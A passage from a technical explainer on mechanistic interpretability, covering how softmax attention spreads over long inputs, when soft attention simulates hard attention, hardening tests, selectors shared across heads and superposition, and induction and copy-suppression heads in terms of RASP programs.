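w = m / (m + (n - m)e^-g)
```

If the gap g is 5, e^-g is 0.0067. With one selected key among 10, that key gets 1/(1 + 9 × 0.0067), or 0.94, of the attention. Among 1,000 keys, it gets 1/(1 + 999 × 0.0067), or 0.13. Each unselected key then gets less than 0.001, but the 999 of them together get 0.87.

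Solving for the gap gives

```
g = ln((n - m)/m) + ln(w/(1 - w))
```

For one key to get 0.9 of the softmax weight when all the other keys have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by about 4.4 at a sequence length of *n* = 10 and 9.1 at *n* = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required gap.

A match on short inputs can therefore weaken on long ones. If the selected keys share their weight equally, the total variation from the predicted row is 1 - *w*, so the IoU is *w*/(2 - *w*). For the head with a gap of 5, the IoU falls from 0.89 at 10 keys to 0.07 at 1,000, although the matching rule has not changed. A weaker match can be distinguished from a change of rule by the logarithm of the ratio between a selected and an unselected weight, which for this head is 5 at both lengths.

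If the number of selected keys grows in proportion to the input, *w* stays the same. In long random strings over 26 letters, about one key in 26 holds the same token as the query, and a gap of 5 gives these keys about 0.86 of the weight at any length. `flip` always selects a single key, so with a fixed gap its *w* falls as the input gets longer.

If the unselected keys have different scores but all are at least *g* below the selected keys, the formula gives a lower bound on the selected keys' weight. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) derive this bound in *SSA* for a single selected key and conclude that a gap of about 4 brings its weight close to 1. That is roughly true for short inputs. With a gap of 4, the bound is 0.86 for 10 keys but only 0.22 for 200, the length of the longest sequences they tested.

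### One winner, ties and graded weights

Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring keys. There are several versions, and they differ when keys tie. For scores of 3, 1, 3 and 0:

| Kind of attention | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winner, leftmost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One winner, rightmost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal among ties | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
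| Softmax | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

The names for these two kinds of attention vary between papers. *The Transformer Cookbook* uses "unique-hard" for attention to a single top-scoring position and "average-hard" for attention split equally among ties. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) calls them "hard" and "saturated", and some other papers use "hard" for the version with ties.

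RASP's `aggregate` corresponds to average-hard attention (the third row of the table), except when a selector marks nothing. If all the keys then have the same low score, average-hard attention weights them all equally, whereas RASP returns its default value. `select_best` is closer to attention that picks a single key.

Trained heads rarely produce exact ties. If two keys score 3.00 and 2.99, softmax gives them almost equal weights, but either kind of hard attention gives all the weight to the first. Average-hard attention, applied literally, would turn a head that averages several keys into one that looks up a single key. A fair hard version of such a head needs to treat close scores as tied, for instance all scores within 0.5 of the highest.

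### What a threshold discards

A simple way to turn a trained map into a selector is to mark every weight above a threshold as T and the rest as F. A fixed threshold works badly because the right value depends on how many keys the head selects. For example, a head that implements the `length` selector exactly on 50 tokens gives each key a weight of 0.02, so a threshold of 0.1 would mark every key as F. Setting the threshold at half the largest weight in each row avoids this.

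Even then, the thresholded row doesn't show the total weight of the small entries. In the example with 1,000 keys, it marks only the correct key, although 87% of the head's attention goes to the other keys. The effect on the output depends on the value vectors. The unselected values may largely cancel if they point in many different directions, but if they share a component, it could outweigh the selected value.

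Thresholding also removes differences among the larger weights, which matter for a head that counts through BOS. In the earlier example, the trained row for the first "a" of "§aab" was (0.40, 0.25, 0.25, 0.10). A threshold of 0.20 gives T T T F, which is exactly the right selector, and dividing by the row total gives § a weight of 1/3. But suppose the feed-forward network uses the formula adapted to this head, 1.6(1/x - 1):

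| Version of the row | Weight on § | Network's result | Rounded count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.40 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Thresholded and divided | 1/3 | 3.2 | 3 |
| All weight on the top key | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correct count is 2. The thresholded map matches the program perfectly, but using it would make this model's answer wrong.

In other heads, such as those of the softmax counting models without BOS, the weights that the selector sets to zero carry the information. The sorting model that Huang and colleagues decompiled ends its list when attention spreads out. A one-hot map, which puts all of each row's weight on one key, cannot show that spread.

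### Attention spreads out as inputs grow

A head could avoid fading if its score gap kept growing with the length of the input, but Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the gap cannot keep growing in a broad class of transformers. If all *n* scores in a row lie within a range of width δ, no key can get more than e^δ/*n* of the weight, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

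The scores have such a limit whenever the input vectors come from a finite set. Each layer applies continuous functions and takes weighted averages, so the vectors stay within a bounded region however long the input is. The queries, keys and their dot products are then bounded too. The theorem assumes that the head can attend to the whole input and that the softmax has a fixed temperature above zero. (The temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax, so a lower one sharpens attention.)

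Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and predict one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. At that size the head attended sharply to the largest item, but on larger sets its attention drifted towards uniform. The accuracies are averages over ten seeds:

| Items | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
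| Accuracy | 98.6% | 89.7% | 70.1% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

The growing number of keys may explain only part of the decline. The items came from the same distribution at every size, so in larger sets the second-largest item tends to be closer to the maximum, which also narrows the score gap.

They also measured score ranges in two of Google's language models, using a computer program of about 4,000 tokens as input. The range averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B. With a range of 5.7, one key among 4,000 can get at most 7% of the weight, and only if it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest. The widest range in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which would allow one key to get over 99%. At this length, a typical head in these models could not closely match a selector that marks one key, but a few could.

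Lowering the temperature widens the gap. Veličković and colleagues set the temperature separately for each row, according to how spread out the attention was, which raised accuracy on 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. They warn against setting it to zero in a trained model, because on large inputs the wrong item sometimes has the highest score and would then get all the weight.

Another remedy is to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the input length. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes a version in which each head learns a multiplier *s*. The gap becomes *g* × *s* × ln *n*, so for one selected key

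```
w = 1 / (1 + (n - 1)n^(-gs))
```

If *gs* is 1, the selected key keeps about half the weight at any length. If *gs* is 2, its weight approaches 1 as the input grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces language models' retrieval failures over very large contexts to the spreading of attention, then considers the same scaling for these models. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces softmax with entmax, which can give low-scoring keys a weight of exactly zero, so adding more such keys need not change a head's attention pattern.

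The opposite failure occurs when an input contains an unusually large value. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive, using numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a test sequence contained the number 70, an attention layer gave it nearly all the weight, and the model called the whole sequence positive. The task requires a broad selector because every number must be checked. An attention map that matches such a selector on ordinary inputs can still concentrate on one key when the numbers are larger.

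### When soft attention can simulate hard attention

Many RASP programs work at every input length, which seems to conflict with how attention spreads. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* examines what a softmax transformer would need to run such programs. It starts from a 2020 theorem by Michael Hahn. Suppose a softmax transformer has fixed parameters and bounded position encodings, and its position-wise operations can magnify differences only by a limited factor. Then changing one input token changes any output by at most a constant divided by the input length. With hard attention, one token can change the output by a fixed amount at any length. A softmax model that simulates hard attention at every length must therefore violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

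One way is to lower the temperature as inputs get longer. For a single winner, *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a bound on the total absolute difference between the one-hot row and the softmax row:

```
Σ_j |hard_j - soft_j| ≤ 2n e^-g
```

If the values are all 0 or 1 and no input is longer than *N*, a gap of ln(8*N*) keeps the error in the head's output to at most 1/4. For *N* = 1,000, this is about 9. A feed-forward network can then round the output to 0 or 1. So a head with only 0.8 of its weight on the correct key may have exactly the same effect on later layers as a perfect selector.

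Errors are harder to control when the values are not limited to 0 and 1, because each layer passes its error on to the next. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* proves that soft attention with a low enough temperature can still simulate any transformer with average-hard attention. The required temperature depends on the input length and the smallest score gap, and it depends exponentially on the number of layers.

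Position encodings that grow with the position offer another way. Suppose a head should attend to position *t*, and the encodings contain both *j* and *j*². The head can then compute

```
score(j) = γ(2tj - j²) = γt² - γ(j - t)²
```

The term γt² is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. With γ = 3, each of the target's neighbours gets e^-3, or about 0.05, times the target's weight, and keys two places away get e^-12 times the target's weight. The weights fall so quickly with distance that the target keeps at least 0.91 of the total at any sequence length. A head for `flip` could stay sharp in this way. The theorem of Veličković and colleagues does not rule this out, because the encodings no longer come from a finite set.

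Limited numerical precision can also make softmax exactly hard. If the gap g is large enough, e^-g rounds to zero and the unselected keys get no weight. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves this for a construction with a gap of 256, where the head returns the selected value exactly, regardless of the row's length. The proof does not extend to exact real numbers. The widest range of scores measured in Gemma 7B was only about 33, but a gap of that size would still leave the other keys with almost no weight on a million-token input.

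Layer normalization in its original form violates another of Hahn's assumptions, because dividing by a very small standard deviation can magnify tiny differences. Without such a device, simulations tend to hold only up to some input length. For example, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) proves a result for average-hard attention and extends it to softmax up to a certain length.

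All of these are constructions, and training may not find them. A researcher comparing a trained model with a RASP program therefore has to measure whether the model's small attention weights affect its output.

### Replacing a trained map with a one-hot map

The hardening test moves all of each row's attention weight to the highest-scoring key, leaves the rest of the model unchanged and compares the predictions before and after. If the predictions agree, the smaller weights made no difference on those inputs. The test suits selectors that mark one key per row. If a selector marks several, the test would replace an average of their values with a single value, so it would be fairer to split the weight equally among the keys with nearly tied top scores.

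Friedman and colleagues applied the test to their two-layer bracket models. They hardened only the second layer, which looks up the last unmatched opening bracket. The first layer appears to use broad attention to compute the nesting depth, and a one-hot map would disrupt that computation.

The training data contained 200,000 strings nested up to ten deep. One test set reused the bracket structures from training with different bracket types. Two others contained new structures, in shorter and longer strings, and a fourth contained deeper nesting. The researchers scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners and averaged the results over three seeds.

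The hardened models closely matched the originals on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where the originals were about 75% accurate and the hardened models did slightly better. The improvement was greatest at higher depths and when the original head already gave the correct bracket the most weight. In the latter cases, the original model had predicted wrongly because the head also gave weight to other keys.

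The second-layer head thus behaves like a selector at familiar depths. At greater depths, the trained model performs worse than a RASP program with an exact lookup would predict. By contrast, when the keys and queries were simplified to eight dimensions, the model did worse than the original at depths 11 and 12.

The tests covered only one layer of small models. Hardening several layers at once could change the predictions more, because each layer would receive altered inputs. The result may also depend on sequence length: a head with a gap of 5 may pass the test on 10 keys, where hardening moves only 6% of its weight, but fail on 1,000, where it moves 87%.

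In an earlier experiment, *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) multiplied all the weights of trained models by 1,000, which enlarges the score gaps and makes attention almost hard. It then measured the cosine similarity between the models' internal vectors before and after the change. In the final layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for the language models T5 and XLNet but 0.65 for RoBERTa. It was lower for randomly initialised versions of all the models, and close to zero for all of these except T5.

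In smaller language models that Merrill and colleagues trained, the similarity reached 1.00. Most of the hardened heads in these models attended either to about one position or to nearly all visible positions, much like the selectors for `flip` and `length`. The researchers also found that the overall size of T5's weights grew in proportion to the square root of training time. Larger query and key weights widen the gaps between attention scores, so training may push heads towards hard attention without explicitly rewarding it. However, the similarity experiment compared internal vectors, which can be similar even when the models' predictions differ.

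### Hardening during training

Several newer experiments build the hardening into training. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies the models that Friedman, Wettig and Chen designed for conversion into Python. These models' choices gradually sharpen during training. Partway through training on addition, one model got every answer digit right on 90.50% of the problems, but the program extracted from it at that point did so on only 14.16%. Extraction also makes the choice of variables and the feed-forward networks discrete, so attention may not be the only cause of the drop.

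Discrete models can do very well on simpler tasks once the sharpening is complete. The best sorting model in the same study got every test sequence right, and the best reversal model got 99.79% right. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use a similar gradual sharpening in an architecture they call the Discrete Transformer, and they also extract readable programs from it.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) tracks the difference between soft and hard attention throughout training. In its 77-million-parameter model, each position eventually reads only from the latest key that exactly matches its query. Early in training, replacing the soft version with this exact operation greatly increased the loss, but by the end the two losses were nearly identical. In a run without the gradual hardening, no query ever found a matching key. The model trained as if it had no attention,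 and its final loss was 5.497 instead of 3.542.

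## One selector across several heads, and several selectors in one head

The comparisons so far pair each selector with one head, but neither RASP nor training guarantees this pairing. In a RASP program, `aggregate` calls with the same selector can share a head if they belong to the same layer, because the head's value vector can hold several variables. For example, the Shuffle-Dyck program in *Thinking Like Transformers* checks two types of bracket. It averages over the current position and all earlier ones four times, once for each bracket character, and one head can compute all four averages.

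A program may also need the same selector in two layers. The counting program for brackets of one type uses `before` to compute `balance` and again to compute `failed`. Because `failed` depends on `balance`, it needs another head in a later layer. A transformer that implements this program should therefore have two heads with the same map, both of which it needs.

Training can produce arrangements that no RASP compiler would. Several heads in one layer may compute the same selector, or each compute part of it, and a single head may apply different selectors to different inputs.

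### Duplicate heads

Suppose two heads in the same layer both carry out `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` on "§aab":

```
      §     a     a     b
§     1     0     0     0
a     0     1/2   1/2   0
a     0     1/2   1/2   0
b     0     0     0     1
```

Write M_h for the product W_O W_V of head *h*, which determines what the head moves. With P as the shared map, the two heads together add

```
Σ_j P[i][j] M_1 x_j + Σ_j P[i][j] M_2 x_j = Σ_j P[i][j] (M_1 + M_2) x_j
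```

This is the output of a single head with the matrix M_1 + M_2. If one head passes on 0.7 times each position's index and the other passes on 0.3 times the index, the sum of their outputs is the average index of the selected positions, 1.5 for each "a" and 3 for "b". Any two numbers that add up to 1 give the same result.

Heads with duplicate attention maps can still be useful because together they can pass on more information. With value vectors of length 64, one head can pass on at most 64 independent numbers from each position, while two can pass on 128.

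Language models contain many similar heads, and one program often fits several of them. *ProxyAttn* (2025), which speeds up attention by using a few heads' scores to approximate the rest, reports that on long texts many heads focus on largely the same tokens, particularly in deeper layers. The heads still differ in how strongly they concentrate on those tokens.

### A selector divided between heads

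In the next example, head A matches "a" and head B matches "b". Each rests on § when the current token belongs to the other head:

```
Head A                          Head B

      §     a     a     b             §     a     a     b
§     1     0     0     0       §     1     0     0     0
a     0     1/2   1/2   0       a     1     0     0     0
a     0     1/2   1/2   0       a     1     0     0     0
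b     1     0     0     0       b     0     0     0     1
```

Let both heads pass on the index of each position. The index of § is 0, so a head that rests there adds nothing:

```
head A writes    [0, 1.5, 1.5, 0]
head B writes    [0, 0,   0,   3]
sum              [0, 1.5, 1.5, 3]
```

The sum equals what `aggregate` returns for the indices with the undivided selector. But on the three letter rows, head A's map has an IoU of only 0.50 with the predicted map, head B's has 0.20, and the average of the two has 0.33. In the average, every letter puts half its weight on § and half on its own copies, which looks like one head that splits its attention instead of two specialised heads.

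Averaging can also produce a false match. Suppose head C attends to the first copy of the current letter and head D to the last. For each "a", C's row is (0, 1, 0, 0) and D's is (0, 0, 1, 0). Their average is (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), which matches the selector's row exactly. If both heads pass on the index unchanged, they write 1 + 2 = 3, twice the average index, and a later layer can halve it. But if C passes on the index with a minus sign, they write -1 + 2 = 1, the distance between the copies, even though the averaged map is the same.

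### Combining heads through their outputs

Averaging maps goes wrong because it ignores the matrices M_h. The layer adds this to the residual stream at position *i*:

```
out_i = Σ_h Σ_j A_h[i][j] M_h x_j
```

To find where one piece of information came from, choose the direction *u* in the residual stream that represents it. The contribution of position *j* is then

```
Σ_h A_h[i][j] (u · M_h x_j)
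```

These contributions can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the example with the minus sign, the first "a" contributes -1 and the second contributes 2, so the subtraction is visible. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the same calculation for features found in the output of an attention layer in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, and call it direct feature attribution.

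D-RASP similarly keeps the heads separate. Huang and colleagues give each head its own variables and recover the layer's output by multiplying each variable by its head's matrix and adding the results. A selector split between two heads therefore appears in the extracted program as two `aggregate` lines with different rule tables.

### One head with several rules

A single head can switch between rules if one of them produces higher scores than the other. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the key one place to the left. If the current token is "?", it also adds 10 to the score of the key at position 1. On "§ab?", with a causal mask, its map is:

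```
      §       a       b       ?
§     1       0       0       0
a     0.993   0.007   0       0
b     0.007   0.987   0.007   0
?     0.000   0.993   0.007   0.000
```

The letters attend to the previous position, but "?" attends to the first letter. For "?", the previous position still gets 5 points, but the key at position 1 gets 10.

On strings without "?", this head matches `select(indices, indices-1, ==)` very closely. If question marks were rare in the test set, the difference would barely affect the mean score. Scoring the rows separately for each query token would reveal it.

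Ordinary RASP can express the combined rule with one selector, as long as an elementwise operation computes the target first:

```
target = 1 if tokens=="?" else indices - 1;
mixed  = select(indices, target, ==);
```

A mixed head is therefore compatible with RASP, but the candidate program has to include the condition. He and colleagues mention a real example, successor heads, which earlier researchers identified by their ability to turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". The same heads also complete acronyms and copy tokens.

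Mixing can cause errors when a head has too few dimensions. Franco and colleagues trained small heads to match more pairs of features than the heads had dimensions. Most of the heads' singular vectors still corresponded to a single pair, but the surplus pairs mainly shared the weakest vector. The heads could not distinguish pairs that shared a vector, so they sometimes matched a feature from one pair with a feature from another.

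### Attention superposition

Splitting and mixing can occur together. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer implements more attention rules than it has heads, by spreading each rule over several heads and using each head for several rules.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model with two heads, trained to reproduce the combined effect of five synthetic sparse attention maps. Each map had its own sparse matrix for the information to move. The model learned how much of each map and matrix to put into each head, and arranged the five in a regular geometric pattern. This happened mainly when the matrices were sparse. The model received the five maps ready-made, so the experiment does not show that queries and keys could produce the mixed maps.

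Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer of an 18-layer transformer language model (*Progress on Attention*). The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which moved between positions according to its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention maps. When the researchers restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

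Some of that gap may arise because the unrestricted version has more freedom. But the single-head features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens much more often, as one would expect if each head's map mixes several rules. Some unrestricted features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, so a subtraction like the one in the example of heads C and D occurs in a real model. Jermyn and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

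Representations also seem to extend across layers. In one experiment, a sparse dictionary trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. The heads that share a selector may therefore be in different layers.

He and colleagues estimated how many heads each rule involves. They replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads, with about 6,000 small units, of which only 64 are active at each token. Each unit writes in a single direction. The researchers then calculated how much each original head contributed to each unit, and counted the heads needed to account for more than 90% of it:

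| Heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| more than 3 | about 1/8 |

By this count, about half the units are spread over several heads, although the paper's main text gives a figure of about 25%. One unit predicts "you" when that word followed the current token earlier in the text, and it draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer. Both are induction heads, so this unit resembles the duplicate case.

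The counts depend on the replacement, which might divide the layer's work differently from the model. When He and colleagues forced the units to reuse the original heads' query and key weights, the unexplained variance rose slightly, from 11.3% to 12.4%. This is weak evidence that the units do more than copy the original maps.

Decomposing the weights directly gives similar evidence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with six heads per layer into simple parts, about 10,000 of which the model used. The parts in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, even for attention to the previous token, which RASP expresses with one of its simplest selectors.

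### Heads that stay below full attention

If several heads share a rule, no single head has to match the selector closely. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. The images showed handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, and the correct label was always one of the two in the sequence.

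By the end of training, the eight heads in the second layer attended to the label that belonged with the third image, even in test sequences that paired this label with a different image. They then copied it to the output. A selector for this rule would put a weight of 1 on the correct label, but the heads' average weight levelled off at around 0.8.

The heads' average attention maps were nearly identical, but the heads could attend quite differently on individual sequences. The researchers then sharpened one head at a time by lowering its softmax temperature. This improved the head's performance when it was the only active head in the layer, but often made the whole model worse when all eight were active.

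A simple vote shows how this could happen. Suppose that on one sequence, two heads divide their attention between the labels as follows, and the model chooses the label with the larger total:

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Head 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Total after sharpening head 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The model chooses the right label until sharpening puts nearly all of head 1's weight on the wrong one. Sharpening could still improve head 1's performance when it is used alone, if it gives the right label more weight on most other sequences. Without sharpening, head 1's weights are moderate enough for the other head to override it when it is wrong.

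Singh and colleagues suggest that the model stores thousands of associations between images and labels in superposition across the eight heads, but they call this speculative. Their result limits what the hardening test can show, because a head may still be following the expected rule as part of a group even if hardening it alone changes the model's predictions.

### Why one match may need several heads

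Even a selector that marks only one key per row might need more than one head, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) shows why. In the simplest version of the problem it studies, each of *m* tokens has one partner, and the layer must find that partner whenever both are in the input.

One way to store the pairs is to give each token a random key of 1s and -1s and use the partner's key as the query. If each key has 64 entries, the correct pair scores 64, while incorrect pairs typically score around 8 or -8. If every token has its own dimension in the residual stream, one head can store all the pairs, and the key length grows only like log *m*.

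When there are more tokens than dimensions, the tokens' vectors overlap. Each query then picks up fragments of queries meant for other tokens, and this interference grows with the number of pairs stored in the head. Splitting the pairs among several smaller heads reduces it, even if the total key length stays the same.

Adler proves this for a simplified model in which two tokens match if their score exceeds a threshold in any head. The total key length needed, added up over all heads, is proportional to

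```
m log m / d_model
```

where d_model is the width of the residual stream. The best number of heads is proportional to *m*/d_model. The advantage depends on the heads competing. If the layer simply added their scores before applying the threshold, several small heads would be equivalent to one wide head. For softmax attention, Adler's construction needs an extra factor of log *m*. Several heads also had an advantage in experiments with softmax, including some on a complete one-layer transformer with GPT-2's token embeddings.

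A higher ratio *m*/d_model suggests that a selector is more likely to be divided across heads. The 2021 histogram models had far more dimensions than letters, so one head could match every letter. The models of Singh and colleagues had 12,800 classes and 64 dimensions, or 200 classes per dimension. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed had about 65 tokens per dimension. These ratios don't predict an exact number of heads, because the formula leaves out constant factors and a real task may not require a partner for every token.

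### How training divides the work

Capacity can make a split useful, but it does not determine which head gets which part. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, analyse this in a one-layer softmax model with three heads and three input features. Let c_hj be the strength with which head *h* passes on feature *j*. The model's predictions depend only on the total for each feature:

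```
w_j = c_1j + c_2j + c_3j
```

Minimizing the loss determines the heads' total contribution but not each head's share. If the best total is 1, three heads could contribute (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or even (2, -1, 0) with the same loss.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that when all weights start at small random values, gradient descent puts nearly all of each feature in a single head. If the starting values have size α, the other heads' contributions stay below a constant times α⁴.

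For small weights, each contribution c_hj is approximately the product of four weights, one each from the query, key, value and output matrices. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other three, so the contribution of a head with a favourable start grows much faster than the rest. Once that head supplies the whole total, no error remains to make the other contributions grow.

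Each feature is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, independently of the others, so the three features end up in three different heads in only 2/9 of cases. In the other 7/9, at least one head carries two or more features. This theory therefore predicts many mixed heads but hardly any split features, whereas the language-model studies found plenty of splitting.

The difference in capacity may explain the discrepancy. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, each feature has its own dimension and the matrices are diagonal, so features cannot interfere and one head can carry all three without loss. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it could benefit from dividing the work among heads. Neither Adler nor Nguyen and colleagues test this explanation.

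Because selectors are assigned to heads at random, a selector may correspond to head 1 in one training run and head 3 in another, or share a head with a different selector in each. Comparing heads with the same number across runs would therefore show mismatches even if every run had learned the same program.

### Testing a group of heads

When no single head matches a selector, a researcher can look for a group that does. The researcher first scores each head separately for each query token. In the example above, this would show that head A matches the selector perfectly when the query token is "a" and attends to § when it is "b". Heads that match the selector for only some tokens in the alphabet, or that duplicate one another, are candidates for a group. As with single heads, the researcher should choose the group before looking at the test inputs.

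The next step is to compare the group's summed output with what the selector would deliver. If the group acts like one head with the predicted map P, there should be a single matrix M for which

```
Σ_{h in group} Σ_j A_h[i][j] M_h x_j  ≈  M Σ_j P[i][j] x_j + constant
```

The constant can depend on the query token, because a head whose attention rests on § may still add a fixed term. The researcher can fit M on one set of inputs and measure the error on another. Duplicate heads pass this test with M = M_1 + M_2, and heads A and B pass it too. Heads C and D fail when one of them has a minus sign, because the distance between two copies cannot be calculated from their average position.

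Finally, the researcher removes each head alone and then the whole group, measuring the accuracy separately for each query token. Replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs is better than setting it to zero, since later layers may rely on a fixed contribution. The arrangements lead to different results:

| Arrangement | One head removed | Whole group removed |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate heads | little change if the others suffice | errors on all tokens |
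| Selector split by token | errors on that head's tokens | errors on all tokens |
| Heads that cancel each other | errors | little change |

It is necessary to remove heads both one at a time and as a group. Removing them one at a time can make duplicates look useless, and later components may also compensate for a missing head. Heads that cancel each other out can look useless if only the whole group is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this second error by counting two parts of a model as important for an input if they can be removed together but not separately.

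Removing a mixed head disrupts every rule it implements, which makes the results harder to interpret. Errors on inputs where the selector plays no part would suggest that the head has another function.

Removing heads can improve performance. Nguyen and colleagues searched three language models for sets of up to three heads whose removal would raise accuracy on a task. In SmolLM3, removing one such set raised accuracy on arithmetic problems not used in the search from 70.4% to 83.5%. A test that detects only drops in accuracy would miss these heads.

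Their search tested every head alone, kept the best ten, and then tried combinations of those. They point out that this can miss heads that matter only in combination. Trying every group avoids this but adds many comparisons, since 12 heads form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. The chosen group should therefore be compared with the best group that the same search finds in an untrained model. The effect of removing the chosen group should also be compared with the effect of removing random groups of the same size from the same layer.

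## Why equal attention maps can carry different values

A selector is only half of what `aggregate` needs. The other half is the s-op whose values the head moves, and comparing attention maps with selectors leaves it untested. These two programs differ only in that second argument:

```
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens);
mirror  = aggregate(flip, indices);
```

On "hey", `reverse` returns "yeh" and `mirror` returns [2, 1, 0], but both use the selector `flip`, so they give the same attention map. A head that computed `mirror` would match `flip` exactly on every input without reversing the string. Its output would equal `opp_index`, which each position already needs for its query.

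An attention map doesn't show which variable is moved. The programs that Huang and colleagues extract from trained models identify it explicitly, because their method reads it from the value and output matrices.

The separation also limits what one head can do. A key position has the same value vector for every query, so only the amount of that vector each query receives can vary. Elhage and colleagues found errors caused by this limit in one-layer language models. If a head attends to an earlier "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the probability of "mind" and "bay", it makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

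### Two scores for induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, prefix matching and copying, both measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. In copying, the head's output raises the attended token's logit, the score from which the model computes that token's probability. In RASP terms, prefix matching tests the selector and copying tests the second argument of `aggregate`.

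Olsson and colleagues found heads that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Researchers now call these anti-induction heads.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identify induction heads by prefix matching alone, because earlier evidence suggests that nearly all heads have some capacity to copy. That evidence comes from *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), which measured prefix matching and copying in OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters, and removed heads from least to most important. Copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. If copying is so common, a high copying score is a poor way to pick out induction heads. But some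 heads with good prefix matching, such as anti-induction heads, do not copy.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prefix matching and copying. About 51 heads are in the top 5% on each score, but only 7 are in both groups. Unrelated scores would give an overlap of two or three, so the properties do tend to occur together. Still, most of the heads with the strongest prefix matching are not among the strongest copiers. Those heads may still copy to some extent, since the top 5% is a relative threshold.

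Papers differ in whether they identify induction heads by attention alone. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) calls a head an induction head if its average attention to the right token exceeds 0.3, regardless of what it copies. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) multiplies the prefix-matching score by the copying score, so a head that attends correctly but copies nothing scores zero. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training examples that promote induction heads. A search based only on prefix matching did worse than one that also included the value and output matrices.

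### Heads that suppress what they attend to

The best-known examples of equal attention with opposite effects come from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences that repeat one of two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Three "name mover" heads attend from the last position to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise its logit. Two other heads, which they call "negative name movers", also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

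"Interpretability in the Wild" measures what a head writes without using its attention map. It takes the vector at a name's position after the first feed-forward network, multiplies it by the head's W_O W_V and converts the result to logits, which simulates a head that puts all its attention on the name. For the name mover heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the matrix reversed, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for the negative name mover heads and 12% of the time for an average head.

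The same model has heads that resemble `mirror`. At the second "John", its induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", as usual. But on these sentences, later heads use the induction heads' output to detect that "John" is a repeat and to locate its first occurrence. Other heads attend directly to the first "John" and write its position. A researcher who saw only the maps might assume that all these heads copy words.

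*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. According to the head's weights, 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten it suppresses most when it attends to them.

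The head's matching rule is unusual too. It compares each earlier token with the token the model is about to predict, which could be written as

```
suppress = select(tokens, prediction, ==);
```

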